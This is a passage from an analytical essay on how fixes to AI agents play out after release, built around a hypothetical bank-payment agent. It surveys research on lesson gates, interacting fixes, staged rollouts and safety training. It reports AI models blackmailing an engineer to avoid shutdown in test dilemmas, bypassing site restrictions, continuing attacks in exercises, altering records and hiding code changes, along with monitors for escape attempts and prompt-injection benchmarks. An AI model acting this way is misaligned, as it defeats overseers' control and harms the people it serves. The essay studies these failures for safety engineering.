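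In one experiment, 104 of 380 candidate lessons passed the gate. Another 101 helped enough in their intended cases but did too much harm elsewhere. These 101 lessons failed in 22.8% of the cases designed to catch overgeneralization, compared with 1.3% for the lessons that passed. Much of that difference comes from the gate itself, which selected lessons with few such failures. The number of lessons rejected for harm elsewhere matters more, because a team that checked only whether a lesson solved the intended problem would have kept all 101.

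Tang and colleagues also removed parts of the gate to see what each contributed. Without the cases that test for overgeneralization, the share of stored lessons that were harmful rose from 3.6% to 10.6%. Without the archive of solved cases, the damage to earlier abilities rose from 1.3% to 5.2%. Overall success changed less. On WebArena, a benchmark of web tasks, it fell from 39.8% to 37.4% without the overgeneralization cases and to 38.2% without the archive. It fell to 36.7% when a language model judged the lessons instead of the gate checking the results of actual runs.

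Sixteen cases is also a small sample. A lesson that passed all of them could still go wrong in up to 17% of similar cases (the upper end of a one-sided 95% confidence range). If an agent collects hundreds of lessons, some harmful ones will get through. The test cases for lesson 10 also can't show how it will interact with lesson 200. Tang and colleagues deal with part of this problem by recording violations after a lesson is in use and retiring lessons with too many.

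### Fixes that change one another's effects

Testing each fix alone can miss most of its effect. In *DAAF*, Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested five changes to a customer-service agent for a simulated phone company. The changes were replacing the support manual with a step-by-step workflow, editing the policy text and two parts of the prompt, and turning off parallel tool calls. On each of 220 tasks, they added the changes one at a time in two random orders and ran the agent twice at every stage, for a total of 5,280 runs.

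Yuan and colleagues studied five changes to an agent across 220 tasks, giving 1,100 pairs of a change and a task. In 515 of these pairs, the change affected the result at some stage. When they looked only at changes made alone to the original agent, they could detect just 59 of the 515. The average change affected the outcome 11.4% of the time when made alone and 31.0% of the time when combined with others.

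Four of the five changes had effects in only 0.5–1.3% of cases alone, but in 21–31% of cases in combination. The fifth, apparently the new support workflow, must therefore have accounted for nearly all the effects of single changes. This looks like the fault masking in the bank's agent. If the agent fails early because of a poor manual, better instructions for a later step can't change the result. Once the workflow gets the agent past that failure, those instructions begin to matter. A team that tried the instructions first would wrongly discard them.

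In 472 of the 1,100 pairs, the direction of the effect depended on the order in which the researchers made the changes. Many of these changes probably had an effect in one order and none in the other, as masking would produce. Some of the differences must be noise, since each comparison used only two runs per stage. So the count doesn't show that 43% of the changes helped in one order and harmed in the other.

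Yuan and colleagues used these results to train a system that picks one change for a failed run. On 114 new tasks, its choices rescued 62.7% of the original failures, while rerunning the unchanged agent rescued 12.0%. They then tried adding a second change. An edit to the prompt's instructions, which had looked best in the training combinations, raised the rescue rate to 81.5%. The other three made no clear difference, although the edit to the policy text seemed to break a few more tasks that had worked. There were only 31 such tasks, so breaking one changes the breakage rate by more than 3 percentage points.

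Testing every combination of fixes soon becomes impractical, because five fixes can be on or off in 32 ways and twenty in more than a million. But a company can test each new fix on the current version of the agent, with all the earlier fixes in place, and occasionally remove an old fix to see whether the agent still needs it. It could also retry fixes it once rejected, because a later fix may have removed whatever was hiding their benefit.

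### Lessons that do transfer

Accumulating fixes doesn't always lead to a plateau. Kansal, Ullrich and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Forget What You Just Learned*, report a method called Self-Direction whose lessons help with tasks the agent has never seen. When an agent fails a task, it reviews the run and writes up to 24 short examples of better behavior. The system uses them to train a small adapter, a removable set of extra weights for the model. The agent then tries again with the adapter attached. If that fails, it makes a last attempt without the adapter.

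In the clearest test of transfer, the agent learned 28 adapters from its failures on the easiest level of the GAIA benchmark. It then attempted 86 harder questions without training any new adapters. It solved 35 on the first try and another nine with the help of the existing adapters, for a total of 51.2%. Two attempts without adapters would have solved 43%, or about 37 questions, so the adapters helped the agent solve roughly seven more.

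In a smaller test on 24 workflow tasks, three adapters from office operations tasks rescued three of the six failures. Plain retries rescued about a fifth of failures elsewhere on that benchmark, so one of the three rescues may have been luck.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues because the two methods use lessons differently. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, the agent had the lessons from the start of every new task and only one attempt at it. With Self-Direction, the unchanged model always tries first, and a lesson is used only after it fails. A lesson therefore can't turn a first-attempt success into a failure, so r in the earlier formula is zero by design, and any lesson that sometimes works adds to the total.

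Each lesson also stays in its own adapter, so a new lesson can't overwrite an old one. When Kansal and colleagues trained a single adapter on all the lessons together, it performed worse than separate adapters. But an adapter meant for a different task made the agent perform worse than having none. Self-Direction therefore attaches an adapter only after comparing the new task's description with those of the tasks its stored lessons came from.

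The design assumes that a person or program can detect when the agent has failed, and that the agent can safely start again. This suits a question with a checkable answer or a program with tests. At the bank, it would work for the original bug, which produced an error before any money moved. It wouldn't work for an unapproved payment from a joint account, because the payment system might report success and the money would be gone before the second attempt. In that case, the fix has to act on the first attempt, where it can also break things that used to work.

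### When users bring harder tasks

All these experiments use tasks that researchers chose in advance, so they can't show whether people ask more of an agent after a fix, as the bank's customers might. A programmer whose agent handles small repairs well might similarly ask it to build a whole feature.

Suppose people give an agent tasks up to the length at which it still succeeds 80% of the time. Under the rule Ord proposed in 2025, which assumes a constant risk of failure throughout a task, an agent that succeeds on half of one-hour tasks will succeed on 80% of tasks that take about 19 minutes. If fixes let it succeed on half of two-hour tasks, the 80% length also doubles, to about 39 minutes. The falling-risk curve that Ord later preferred gives shorter times, but they double in the same way. If users then bring tasks twice as long, the agent will fail on the longest ones as often as before.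 The company's failure rate could stay the same even though the agent has improved, and each failure might do more damage because more work or money depends on it.

Whether the failures eventually run out depends on how strongly people respond to each fix, as it did with the bank's waiting times. Suppose a release removes 100 failures a month, but the new tasks it attracts bring 50 others. If the next release removes those 50 and attracts 25, and the pattern continues, failures shrink toward zero. If each release instead attracts 10% more failures than it removes, monthly failures go from 100 to 110 to 121 and keep growing. This growth isn't necessarily bad for the bank or its customers, because the new tasks also include successes that nobody could have had before. But it makes a count of failures a poor measure of progress unless the company also tracks the number and difficulty of the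 tasks people bring.

Causal evidence on how users respond to fixes appears to be missing. If people delegate longer tasks than they did a year ago, the reason could be changes in models, prices or habits rather than fixes. Comparing people who choose to give an agent more freedom with those who don't wouldn't isolate the effect of fixes either, because the two groups may differ in other ways. A company could measure the effect by giving a fix to a random half of its customers and comparing the tasks that the two halves bring over the following months. It would also have to count requests made elsewhere, since bank customers who give up on the agent and phone instead, for example, wouldn't appear in the agent's logs.

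## Do fixes for unsafe behavior hold in the situations that follow?

A safety fix is meant to keep an agent from doing something, even if the task then goes unfinished. Suppose the bank adds a guard that rejects any payment from a joint account unless the other holder has approved it, and that the guard never makes a mistake. At step 13, the agent tries to make an unapproved payment and reads the rejection. The customer still wants the bill paid, and the agent has steps left in which to act.

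### After a block

After a rejection, the agent has the same goal but one fewer way to reach it. It could ask the other account holder for approval, which is what the bank wants. It could also pay from an account where the customer is saving for rent, or first move the money out of the joint account, which breaks the bank's rule at a step the guard doesn't check. The old logs show the guard's reach probability, but they contain few runs with either of these workarounds because the old agent had little reason to use them.

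Ending the run removes those states. Suppose a less reliable guard catches 95% of harmful actions, and an agent whose action is rejected tries another way, up to a total of five attempts. If the guard only blocks, at least one harmful action gets through in 22.6% of these runs (1 − 0.95^5). If the run ends at the first catch, only the first attempt can get through, which happens in 5% of runs. The real difference may be larger, because later attempts respond to a rejection and may look less like the cases the guard's designers had in mind. But if other software restarts the stopped task up to four times, the rate returns to 22.6%.

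False alarms are more disruptive when a guard stops the whole run than when it blocks a single step. If the guard wrongly flags 1% of harmless steps, blocking adds an extra step or two each time, while stopping ends 18.2% of harmless 20-step runs. Stopping can also leave a task half done. It therefore suits actions that could do serious harm and that a guard can detect reliably.

Handing the run to a person avoids some of this waste, since a clerk can get the approval and finish the payment. But the clerk has to be available and know what the agent has already done. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, from August 2026, describes a safeguard in which a classifier monitors for a model trying to escape its testing environment or unexpectedly getting internet access. The safeguard blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a human.

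All of these measures depend on a program recognizing the dangerous action, which may get harder for programs that read a model's written reasoning. Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning.

An agent trained to stop on its own could do so in situations that no rule covers. But it may still fail to stop in unfamiliar situations, and because training can change its choices anywhere, it may also start refusing ordinary requests.

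### What agents did when they met restrictions

Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (October 2026) describes actions that Claude should not have taken, such as submitting a sensitive form on a real website. In two of the report's four categories of cases, Claude got around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic found minimal real-world impact and considered the cases much less severe than cybersecurity incidents it had reported in July and September.

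These observed cases show that an agent built on a strong model can treat a restriction as one more obstacle in its task. They don't show how often Claude stopped when it met a restriction, and nobody ran the same tasks with and without the restriction to measure its effect.

The earlier incidents happened during cybersecurity exercises. In a September assessment, Anthropic wrote that the models had never deviated from trying to solve the exercises, although in some cases they had tried to stop the task. Anthropic also edited the record of one incident to include stronger signs that the situation was real. Claude Mythos 5 kept attacking, although it acknowledged that real harm was more likely. So misjudging the situation can't fully explain the behavior, at least for that record. Anthropic thinks such behavior is unlikely in ordinary use, where nobody has told Claude to carry out a cyberattack.

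*Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026) reports that Anthropic has since cut live web access for its internal evaluations. This keeps the model out of the situations where it bypassed site limits but doesn't change what it would do in them. It also means those evaluations can no longer show how the model behaves on the live web.

### Lessons that carry over and lessons that don't

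Anthropic has published more systematic evidence on training. Its Claude 4 models sometimes did serious harm in fictional dilemmas, for example by blackmailing an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) traces this mainly to the models' safety training, which consisted almost entirely of chats without tools and didn't carry over well to acting as an agent.

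They first tried the obvious fix, training Claude Sonnet 4 on thousands of similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well. They then tried versions in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons. In a third, quite different kind of training data, a user faces a dilemma and the AI only gives advice. The table shows how often the model misbehaved, averaged over tests of blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime.

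| Added training | Tokens of text | Misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Good behavior in similar dilemmas | 30 million | 15% |
| Good behavior with ethical reasons | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users | 3 million | About 1% |

The advice matched the best result with about 1/28 as much text, and it did better on a broader automated audit. The quality of the advice mattered a lot. In the last step of producing it, Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why. Without that step, the misbehavior rate was 19%.

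Training on the similar dilemmas, by contrast, didn't reduce misbehavior on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such a fix risky because it makes misbehavior harder to detect without reducing it much overall. The bank would have the same problem if it trained its agent on recorded failures and then tested it on similar cases.

Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model trained on such dilemmas, seems to show the effect. It almost never blackmailed anyone in the tests, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which was not trained on the dilemmas. This is weaker evidence than the experiments because the models also differ in other ways.

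Kutasov and colleagues also trained a model on documents about the constitution and stories of AIs behaving well. This training cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, although few of the documents and stories resembled the tests. The benefit of the constitution training lasted through later reinforcement learning, at least in runs that used tasks about avoiding harm.

In December 2026, Lindsey nevertheless wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible because Kutasov and colleagues tried many datasets on older models and highlighted the ones that worked unusually well, while Lindsey was judging alignment training in general. Kutasov and colleagues' own first attempt, which used examples close to the test, generalized poorly. Explaining reasons seems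 to be able to help training generalize, but a company can't assume that its own training has generalized.

New scenarios also continue to reveal new problems. After reporting substantial progress on the original blackmail tests, Anthropic described case studies in which agents altered records, hid a code change or mislabeled a transcript. The researchers were looking for such failures, so the case studies don't show that the earlier fixes caused them.

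### Collecting failures again after each fix

Because a fix can lead an agent into new trouble, Yin, Li and Wang (2026), in *On-Policy Self-Evolution via Failure Trajectories for Agentic Safety Alignment*, collect failures anew from each version of the agent. Their method, FATE, repeats these steps:

1. The current agent attempts a set of tasks. Automatic checks score each run for security, usefulness, needless refusal and valid use of tools.
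2. For each failed run, the same model proposes eight corrected runs. Where possible, the system resets the environment, carries out each correction and scores the result.
3. The system discards corrections that are not useful enough, refuse needlessly or misuse tools. It also drops any that another correction equals on every score and beats on at least one.
4. The model trains on a selection of the remaining corrections and then on new attempts at repair, with rewards based on the same scores.

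Like DAgger, FATE collects data by running the latest policy, so a failure that first appears after one round can be included in the next round's data. But FATE has no expert and learns only from failed runs. It also starts a new dataset each round, so it lacks DAgger's protection against forgetting old corrections while learning new ones.

Yin and colleagues tested it on AgentDojo, where the data an agent reads can contain malicious instructions, and on AgentHarm, where users make harmful requests. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model after two rounds, on tasks that the training hadn't used. The middle column shows the results for a version that selected corrections only for security.

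| | Original agent | Security only | FATE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious instructions succeed | 81.2% | 55.2% | 54.0% |
| Agent completes the user's task despite the attack | 13.2% | 28.6% | 39.2% |
| Agent complies with harmful requests | 71.9% | 14.1% | 12.5% |
| Agent properly refuses harmful requests | 15.6% | 70.3% | 81.2% |

The last two columns are almost the same for successful attacks, but one agent completes 39.2% of its users' tasks under attack and the other 28.6%. A team that measured only successful attacks would miss this difference. Here, FATE improved safety without making the agent more cautious overall. It also raised success on harmless tasks from 74.2% to 83.6% and reduced needless refusals from 10.4% to 8.2%.

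Corrections from a stronger outside model worked less well than the agent's own. Attacks succeeded 56.8% of the time and the agent completed 34.4% of tasks with the outside model's corrections. This fits the earlier finding that the best repair depends on which agent carries it out.

More than half of the attacks still succeeded after training, and the success rate on banking tasks was 59.4%, so an agent like this would still need safeguards. The experiments did not include a version that kept reusing the failures from the first round, so we don't know how much the fresh failures contributed. If the automatic checks miss a subtle kind of harm, the agent can also learn from corrections that contain it.

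### Failures nobody has a test for

Once a failure has a good test, AI agents can do much of the work of finding a fix. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an agent that reduced problems such as political bias and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users when they are wrong. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) reported a larger study of ten failures, including deception and obeying malicious instructions hidden in data.

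Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tested training methods on small open models. For each of ten failures, they tried to improve three to five benchmarks. Improvement was the share of the gap to a perfect score that a method closed, and the agents' score was the geometric mean across benchmarks, so a method that failed to improve even one benchmark scored zero. This favors fixes that work in several settings. For all ten failures, the top method also helped on a benchmark the agents had never seen, and the selected methods mostly reduced the failures in simulated conversations of up to five turns. When the agents optimized a single benchmark, the result didn't generalize.

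Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap on deception, compared with 20% for experienced human researchers. The agents had an advantage, since the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results.

Scores on a test of following instructions also fell for all ten fixes, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. The study's safeguards mostly let these drops through. Each drop was within the margin of error, and the check would reliably reject only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. But it is unlikely that all ten scores fell purely by chance. The bank would want to know this before release, because an agent that follows instructions less well might skip a step in an ordinary payment.

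Chen and colleagues limit their conclusion to "well-characterized failures", meaning ones that researchers can already measure. This leaves out problems that are new or too rare to have a benchmark, and failures that appear only when an agent has worked on something for days, which would take many long runs to observe. The study also did not test whether the fixes survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks. The bank's unapproved payment was one of the problems without a benchmark until the bank's agent got past step 6, because hardly anyone had reason to write a test for it before then.

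### Telling new states from a narrow lesson

A safety fix may fail because it leads the agent into situations where the agent was never safe, or because the agent learned to behave safely only in cases much like the training examples. To tell these explanations apart, a company needs to know how often runs reach the risky situations and how often the agent fails once it is there.

Suppose the bank trains its agent to get approval before paying from a joint account. Before the training, in 20 of every 1,000 runs, the agent moved money out of a joint account in some other way, and in 10 of those runs it did so without approval. The table shows what the bank might find afterwards.

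| After training | Runs that move money this way | Without approval |
|---|---|---|
| Agent reaches the situation more often | 60 | 30 (50%) |
| Nothing changes in this situation | 20 | 10 (50%) |
| Agent behaves worse in this situation | 20 | 16 (80%) |

In the first row, the 20 extra failures occur because the agent reaches the situation more often. In the second row, the fix didn't make any new states reachable, but the lesson about payments didn't extend to transfers. Both explanations can apply at once. If the lesson had extended to transfers, the 50% in the first row would have been lower, so the bank could both improve the training and add a check on transfers.

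These rates can mislead if the 60 runs involve different customers from the original 20. The engineers should therefore fork the new version's runs when they reach this situation and let both versions continue from there several times. If the old version fails just as often, the training didn't make the agent worse in those states.

Researchers can test whether a fix taught only a narrow lesson by keeping the situation the same and changing a detail that shouldn't matter, such as calling an account "shared" instead of "joint". Kutasov and colleagues found that, in a test about sabotaging cancer research, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers chose the scenario, so the fix can't have led the model into a new situation. Part of what the model had learned was apparently tied to the name. The cases in Anthropic's October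 report could reflect either a narrow lesson or new situations created by the fix, because there are no figures for how often Claude reached such restrictions and how often it stopped.

The test may also be misleading. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety evaluations and in real use, on long tasks where an agent meets a warning, restriction or obstacle. All six did worse in the evaluations than in comparable real situations. Telling an agent that it was in an evaluation made no significant difference. Telling it the evaluation's purpose changed the results substantially, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was right. An agent that fails a test of whether it stops may therefore have misunderstood the test's purpose, and the bank should compare its choices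 in the test with its choices in similar live cases before retraining it.

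## How can a fix be released with limited exposure?

Nobody can test every situation that a fix may lead to, but a company can limit how many customers meet those situations before anyone has examined them. The bank could release its fix to step 6 as follows:

1. Search the old logs for runs that the fix would change, either by checking a guard's condition in each recorded state or by finding the first action that a prompt edit changes. Here the engineers find 120 runs in 1,000, a reach probability of 12%.
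2. Fork those runs at that point in a copy of the bank's systems, and let the fixed agent finish them. Fork the same runs with the old agent as a control.
3. Test similar cases in which the fix should make no difference, such as customers who have already named a suitable account.
4. Give the new version to a small share of customers, with a clerk approving its riskiest payments, and raise the share in stages.
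5. Have the clerk label the new states that turn up, add them to the tests and use them for the next round of fixes.

Schulman and colleagues also branch runs from restored states, and they reduce the noise in such comparisons by using the same random numbers in every branch. The bank could similarly simulate the same network faults in both versions' forks, although it may not be able to control the language model's randomness.

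### How many runs are enough

If the fixed agent fails in a fraction f of the runs that enter the changed set, the probability that n independent runs of this kind all succeed is (1 − f)^n. For f = 5% and n = 60, that is 4.6%. So if 60 such runs contain no failures, the engineers can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 5%. In general, after n such runs without a failure, the 95% upper limit on the failure rate is roughly 3/n.

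Only 12% of ordinary runs enter the changed set, so getting 60 relevant runs takes about 500 ordinary runs but only 60 forked ones. The difference is larger for a fix that fewer runs reach.

| Limit on the failure rate after the fix | Failure-free forks needed | Ordinary runs needed if 12% reach the fix | Ordinary runs needed if 1% reach the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 30 | 250 | 3,000 |
| 5% | 60 | 500 | 6,000 |
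| 1% | 300 | 2,500 | 30,000 |
| 0.1% | 3,000 | 25,000 | 300,000 |

A single failure raises the requirement. For the 5% limit, the engineers would then need 93 runs with no other failures.

The limit to aim for on the later failure rate depends on how much harm a failure can do. If an abort counts as a loss of 1 and a later failure as a loss of 10, as assumed earlier, the fix is worthwhile when the later failure rate is below 10% (ignoring the value of a paid bill), so 30 clean forks would be enough. If a failure could mean a loss of 1,000, the break-even rate would be 0.1%, which takes 3,000 clean forks, but the bank has only 120 affected runs to fork.

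Large problems are much easier to find. In the bank's example, 40% of the runs that got past step 6 because of the fix failed later. Ten forks would have had a 99.4% chance of revealing at least one such failure.

These calculations require independent runs, and repeated forks of one customer's run may not be independent. Suppose the engineers take one run from each of six customers and fork it ten times. If the agent's success depends entirely on whether the customer's account needs a second approval, the 60 forks contain only six independent observations. Six successes are consistent with a failure rate of up to 39%. The engineers would do better to fork 60 different customers' runs once each.

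The forked states also have to be representative of those the new version will meet in use. Suppose the fixed agent fails for half of the customers with joint accounts and for nobody else. If 10% of the forked runs involve a joint account but 40% of real customers have one, the failure rate will be 5% in the test and 20% in use. More forks from the same logs wouldn't reveal the difference.

OpenAI's *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* describes a way to get representative starting points. The method takes recent real conversations, cuts each one off at a certain point, and has the new model write the next response. This works well for problems that show up in one response. But one response can't show where an agent will be 14 steps later, so the bank would need to continue each run to the end.

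### Testing each fix on top of the others

The version the engineers fork should include every earlier fix. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Local Edits, Global Ripples*, built this into a system called RIPPLE. Their agent writes workflows, which are files of instructions that an automated service carries out. When the agent fails, a set of rules classifies the failure and picks a prepared instruction to add to one of seven parts of the prompt.

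RIPPLE first tests each candidate edit by itself and drops those that don't help. It then adds the remaining edits one at a time, running the agent live on a separate set of tasks after each addition. An edit stays if average reward falls by no more than 0.05 and average correctness by no more than 0.10, compared with the agent with only the previously accepted edits.

One edit told the agent to look up only resources that were new to a workflow. It raised the reward by 0.047 when added alone to the original agent, but when RIPPLE added it after four other edits, the share of workflows that passed the service's checks fell from 35.4% to zero. One of those four edits required the agent to replace every reference with a real, current resource. The new edit exempted references already in the file, so out-of-date ones remained and the service rejected the workflow. RIPPLE rejected the edit, but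 a team that tested it only on the original agent would have kept it.

On 39 tasks that RIPPLE hadn't used, the best configuration raised the share of workflows passing the checks from 54.7% to 77.8%. The experiment doesn't show that testing edits in combination caused this gain, because in the closest comparison the agent reached 69.2% with this test and 71.8% without it. The test may be more useful for preventing occasional severe failures than for raising the average.

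Small losses can also add up. The rule allows each edit to lower the reward by up to 0.05, so ten accepted edits could lower it by 0.5. Comparing each release with a fixed older version, as well as with the one it replaces, would reveal a slow decline.

*Reconstruct, Practice, Go Real* (Wang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar rule, which shows how hard it is to protect many tasks with few runs. Its robot agent tries each proposed change five times on each of 22 simulated tasks. A change passes if average success rises and no task loses more than one success in five runs. The system then merges the changes it selects and tests the result again. If an agent succeeded 80% of the time on every task and its runs were independent, comparing it with an identical copy would show at least one task losing more than one success 93% of the time. The real figure is probably much lower, because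 both versions start from the same five initial states.

After 15 rounds, Wang and colleagues stopped making changes and tested the agent on a physical robot, where it succeeded in all 30 trials. That result puts the failure rate below about 10% with 95% confidence. Each of the three tasks had ten trials, so the upper limit on its failure rate is 26% at the same confidence level.

### Limiting how far one update moves the agent

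A developer can also make each update small enough that the agent mostly stays in familiar states. Kakade and Langford proposed a method of this kind, conservative policy iteration. Let π be the old policy and π′ a proposed replacement. At every step, the agent follows π′ with probability α and π otherwise:

π_new(a|s) = (1 − α)π(a|s) + απ′(a|s).

They proved that

V(new) − V(old) ≥ [α/(1 − γ)] × [A − 2αγε/(1 − γ(1 − α))].

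Here γ is a number below 1 that sets how much less a reward counts for each step of delay. A is the average advantage of π′ over the states the old policy visits, and ε is the largest average advantage, positive or negative, that π′ has in any state.

The term with A is the gain in familiar states, and the other term accounts for possible harm in unfamiliar ones. As with the earlier bounds for small changes, this harm requires at least two choices by π′, one that leads the agent to an unfamiliar state and one that goes wrong there. For small α, the chance of both is proportional to α², while the gain is proportional to α. If A is positive, a small enough α therefore guarantees an improvement.

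For a 20-step run, the same argument gives a gain of at least 20αA − 380α²ε. Suppose π′ adds an average of 1 percentage point to the chance of success per step, and changes it by at most 10 points in any state. The formula then guarantees an improvement only if α is below 0.53%, and the largest guaranteed gain, at an α of 0.26%, is less than 0.03 percentage points. The true gain could be much larger, but guaranteed progress is very slow. *Monotone and Conservative Policy Iteration* (2025) also notes that no version of the method keeps its guarantee for each update when the developer has to approximate the values of states and actions, as is usual with large state spaces.

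Schulman and colleagues extended the idea from mixtures to any new policy that stays close enough to the old one. The set of allowed policies is called a trust region. Their theory limits the change in every state, but that is impractical to enforce, so their algorithm limits the average change over the states the old policy visits.

The classical guarantee becomes meaningless for long texts. Li, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning*, calculate it for a 4,096-token answer with a very small change at each token. The resulting limit on the error in the estimated improvement is 1,677, although the maximum reward is 1. They prove tighter limits, but the best one for the same example is still 8.2.

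They also show that the average change can be close to zero even if the policy changes drastically in one rare state. Many bug fixes make this kind of change. A guard that reverses the agent's choice in one run out of 1,000 would satisfy a strict limit on the average change, even if each affected run could then lose a lot of money.

### Mixing runs instead of steps

A staged release assigns each run entirely to the old version or the new one. If 5% of runs go to the new version and the runs don't affect one another, the average result is 95% of the old version's plus 5% of the new version's. As with a small α, this limits how far the overall state distribution can move, in this case to at most 5%. But the new version makes every choice in its own runs, so there it goes as far into new states as it would after a full release.

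Kakade and Langford's guarantee therefore doesn't apply to staged releases. Their method can get a small improvement from a policy π′ that would do harm if it chose every action, because π′ rarely acts twice in the same run. In a staged release, a new version that is worse than the old one is worse at every stage, and giving it a small share of runs only reduces the total harm.

Mixing the two versions at every step would still be a bad way to test the bank's fix. With an α of 5%, about 64% of 20-step runs would include at least one choice by the new version, but almost none would consist only of its choices. The new version might make the first payment on a divided bill, and the old version might then abandon the task. If the bank assigns whole runs to the new version, it can see how that version handles the situations it creates. The bank should also assign versions by customer instead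 of by run, so that someone who returns the next day gets the same version.

### What a release check can detect

Suppose the bank handles 1,000 payments a week and sends 5% of them to the new version. That gives 50 runs a week, and about six of them enter the changed set. Collecting 60 such runs would take ten weeks, instead of half a week with a full release. If 40% of them fail, as in the earlier example, the first week brings two or three failures instead of 48.

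The engineers would notice the problem sooner if they counted only the runs that enter the changed set. Across all runs, later failures rise from 6% to 10.8%, and detecting that rise with 80% probability at the usual 5% significance level takes about 520 runs of each version. Among runs that enter the changed set, later failures rise from zero to 40%, which is obvious after about ten such runs. The old version's software can record when the guard would have acted, so that the engineers compare the same kind of run in both groups.

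Ren and Ahn (2026), in *Closed-Loop Agent Evaluation*, measured what a broader release check could detect, using logs from a business-analysis agent with 1,136 users. They split the users at random into two halves 4,000 times. Both halves had used the same agent, so any alarm was false. A standard test that treated every turn as independent raised at least one false alarm in 98% of the splits, because a few heavy users could shift a rate. A test that grouped turns by user, with thresholds set on other splits, did so in 4.5%.

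They then altered the logs of one half to imitate faults of different sizes. The table shows how large some of these faults had to be for the check to detect them 80% of the time.

| Measure | Normal rate | Smallest rise detected |
|---|---|---|
| Failed turns | 3.6% | 3.2 points |
| Failed in-depth reports | 8.0% | 9.7 points |
| Improper mention of the operating company | 1.6% | 2.1 points |
| User repeats a request | 13.6% | 18.1 points |
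| User repeats a request after a failure | 51.5% | 35.5 points |

The check reliably responds only when the failure rate nearly doubles, and it barely detects changes in how often users repeat themselves. These results are for two equal groups of users. If only 5% of users had the new version, the smallest detectable rise in failures would be about 7 percentage points, by the usual square-root rule. Ren and Ahn haven't yet used the check on a real release, and their altered logs can't show how users would have reacted to the faults as the conversation continued.

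Small declines are hard to detect even with good tests. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's original tests of Claude Code were too narrow to detect the 3% drop in quality that followed its prompt changes in April. A company needs about 2,900 runs of each version to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in success from 80% to 77%. Anthropic also found that several changes reaching different users at different times looked like one vague decline. Recording the exact version used in every run would make such changes easier to separate. Anthropic has since promised gradual rollouts and waiting periods for changes that might make the agent less capable.

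### Extra checks on steps that change something

Most of an agent's steps only gather information. *SABER* (Cuadron, Yu and colleagues, 2025) found that 14–18% of steps on simulated airline and retail tasks changed something outside the agent, such as by cancelling a booking. For Claude Sonnet 4 on airline tasks, each such step added to or missing from a correct solution cut the odds of success by 96%, while each extra or missing lookup cut them by 19%. An agent that normally succeeds 75% of the time has odds of 3 to 1, and a 96% cut lowers them to 0.12 to 1, or an 11% chance of success.

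The benchmark exaggerates the contrast because it scores success largely by the final state of the database, which lookups don't affect. A count also can't show which step went wrong. But the result supports putting the strictest checks on a small part of each run, which takes far less work than checking everything.

Cuadron and colleagues' safeguard reminds the agent of the relevant rules before each of these steps and asks the user to confirm the action. On a corrected version of the airline tasks, it raised a Qwen3 model's success rate from 58.5% to 78.2%. Stronger models gained less, and Claude Sonnet 4 did slightly worse with the safeguard on the corrected retail tasks. A language model played the user, so the study didn't test whether real people would read every request or just click "yes".

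Confirmation also depends on asking the right person. A customer who wants a bill paid from a joint account will confirm the payment, even though the bank's rules require the other holder's approval. During the first stage of the release, a clerk should check such payments before they go through. Once the new version has handled enough of them correctly, the bank could limit the clerk's review to large payments and new payees.

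### What the tests and early stages can miss

A copy of the bank's systems will never match the real ones exactly. Another project with the same name, *SABER* (2026), tests programming agents in isolated software containers and simulated networks, and notes that these do not fully reproduce cloud permissions, multi-user systems or long-running services. At the bank, a payment might succeed in the copy but wait for fraud screening in the real system. The agent could mistake the delay for a failure and pay again. Releasing the fix to the first customers in a staged release therefore also tests how closely the copy matches the real systems.

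Some failures are discovered only after the next stage has begun. A customer may not notice an unapproved payment until the monthly statement arrives, so a week without complaints is weak evidence that the fix works. The bank should make each stage long enough for the most serious failures to appear. Irreversible payments may have to stay under review even after a long period without failures.

Return visits can also be a misleading sign of customer satisfaction. Ren and Ahn found that 79.1% of users returned within seven days after a failure, compared with 60.4% after a success. Many users who returned after a failure were trying again, and 38.6% of the next sessions after a failed one repeated the same request. Checks for execution errors also missed most of the problems. In a sample of 107 sessions, they flagged only six of the 55 that the full set of checks flagged.

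Every release also adds tests, which take time to run and make it more likely that a good version will fail one by chance. Most tests come from states that older versions reached, so the bank could have hundreds for the choice of account and very few for payments that need a second approval, even though the agent now handles such payments every day. The engineers could run most tests in proportion to how often current customers reach the states they test, and always run the tests for rare but serious failures. They should also regularly replace routine cases with new ones from the latest version's runs, including successful runs.
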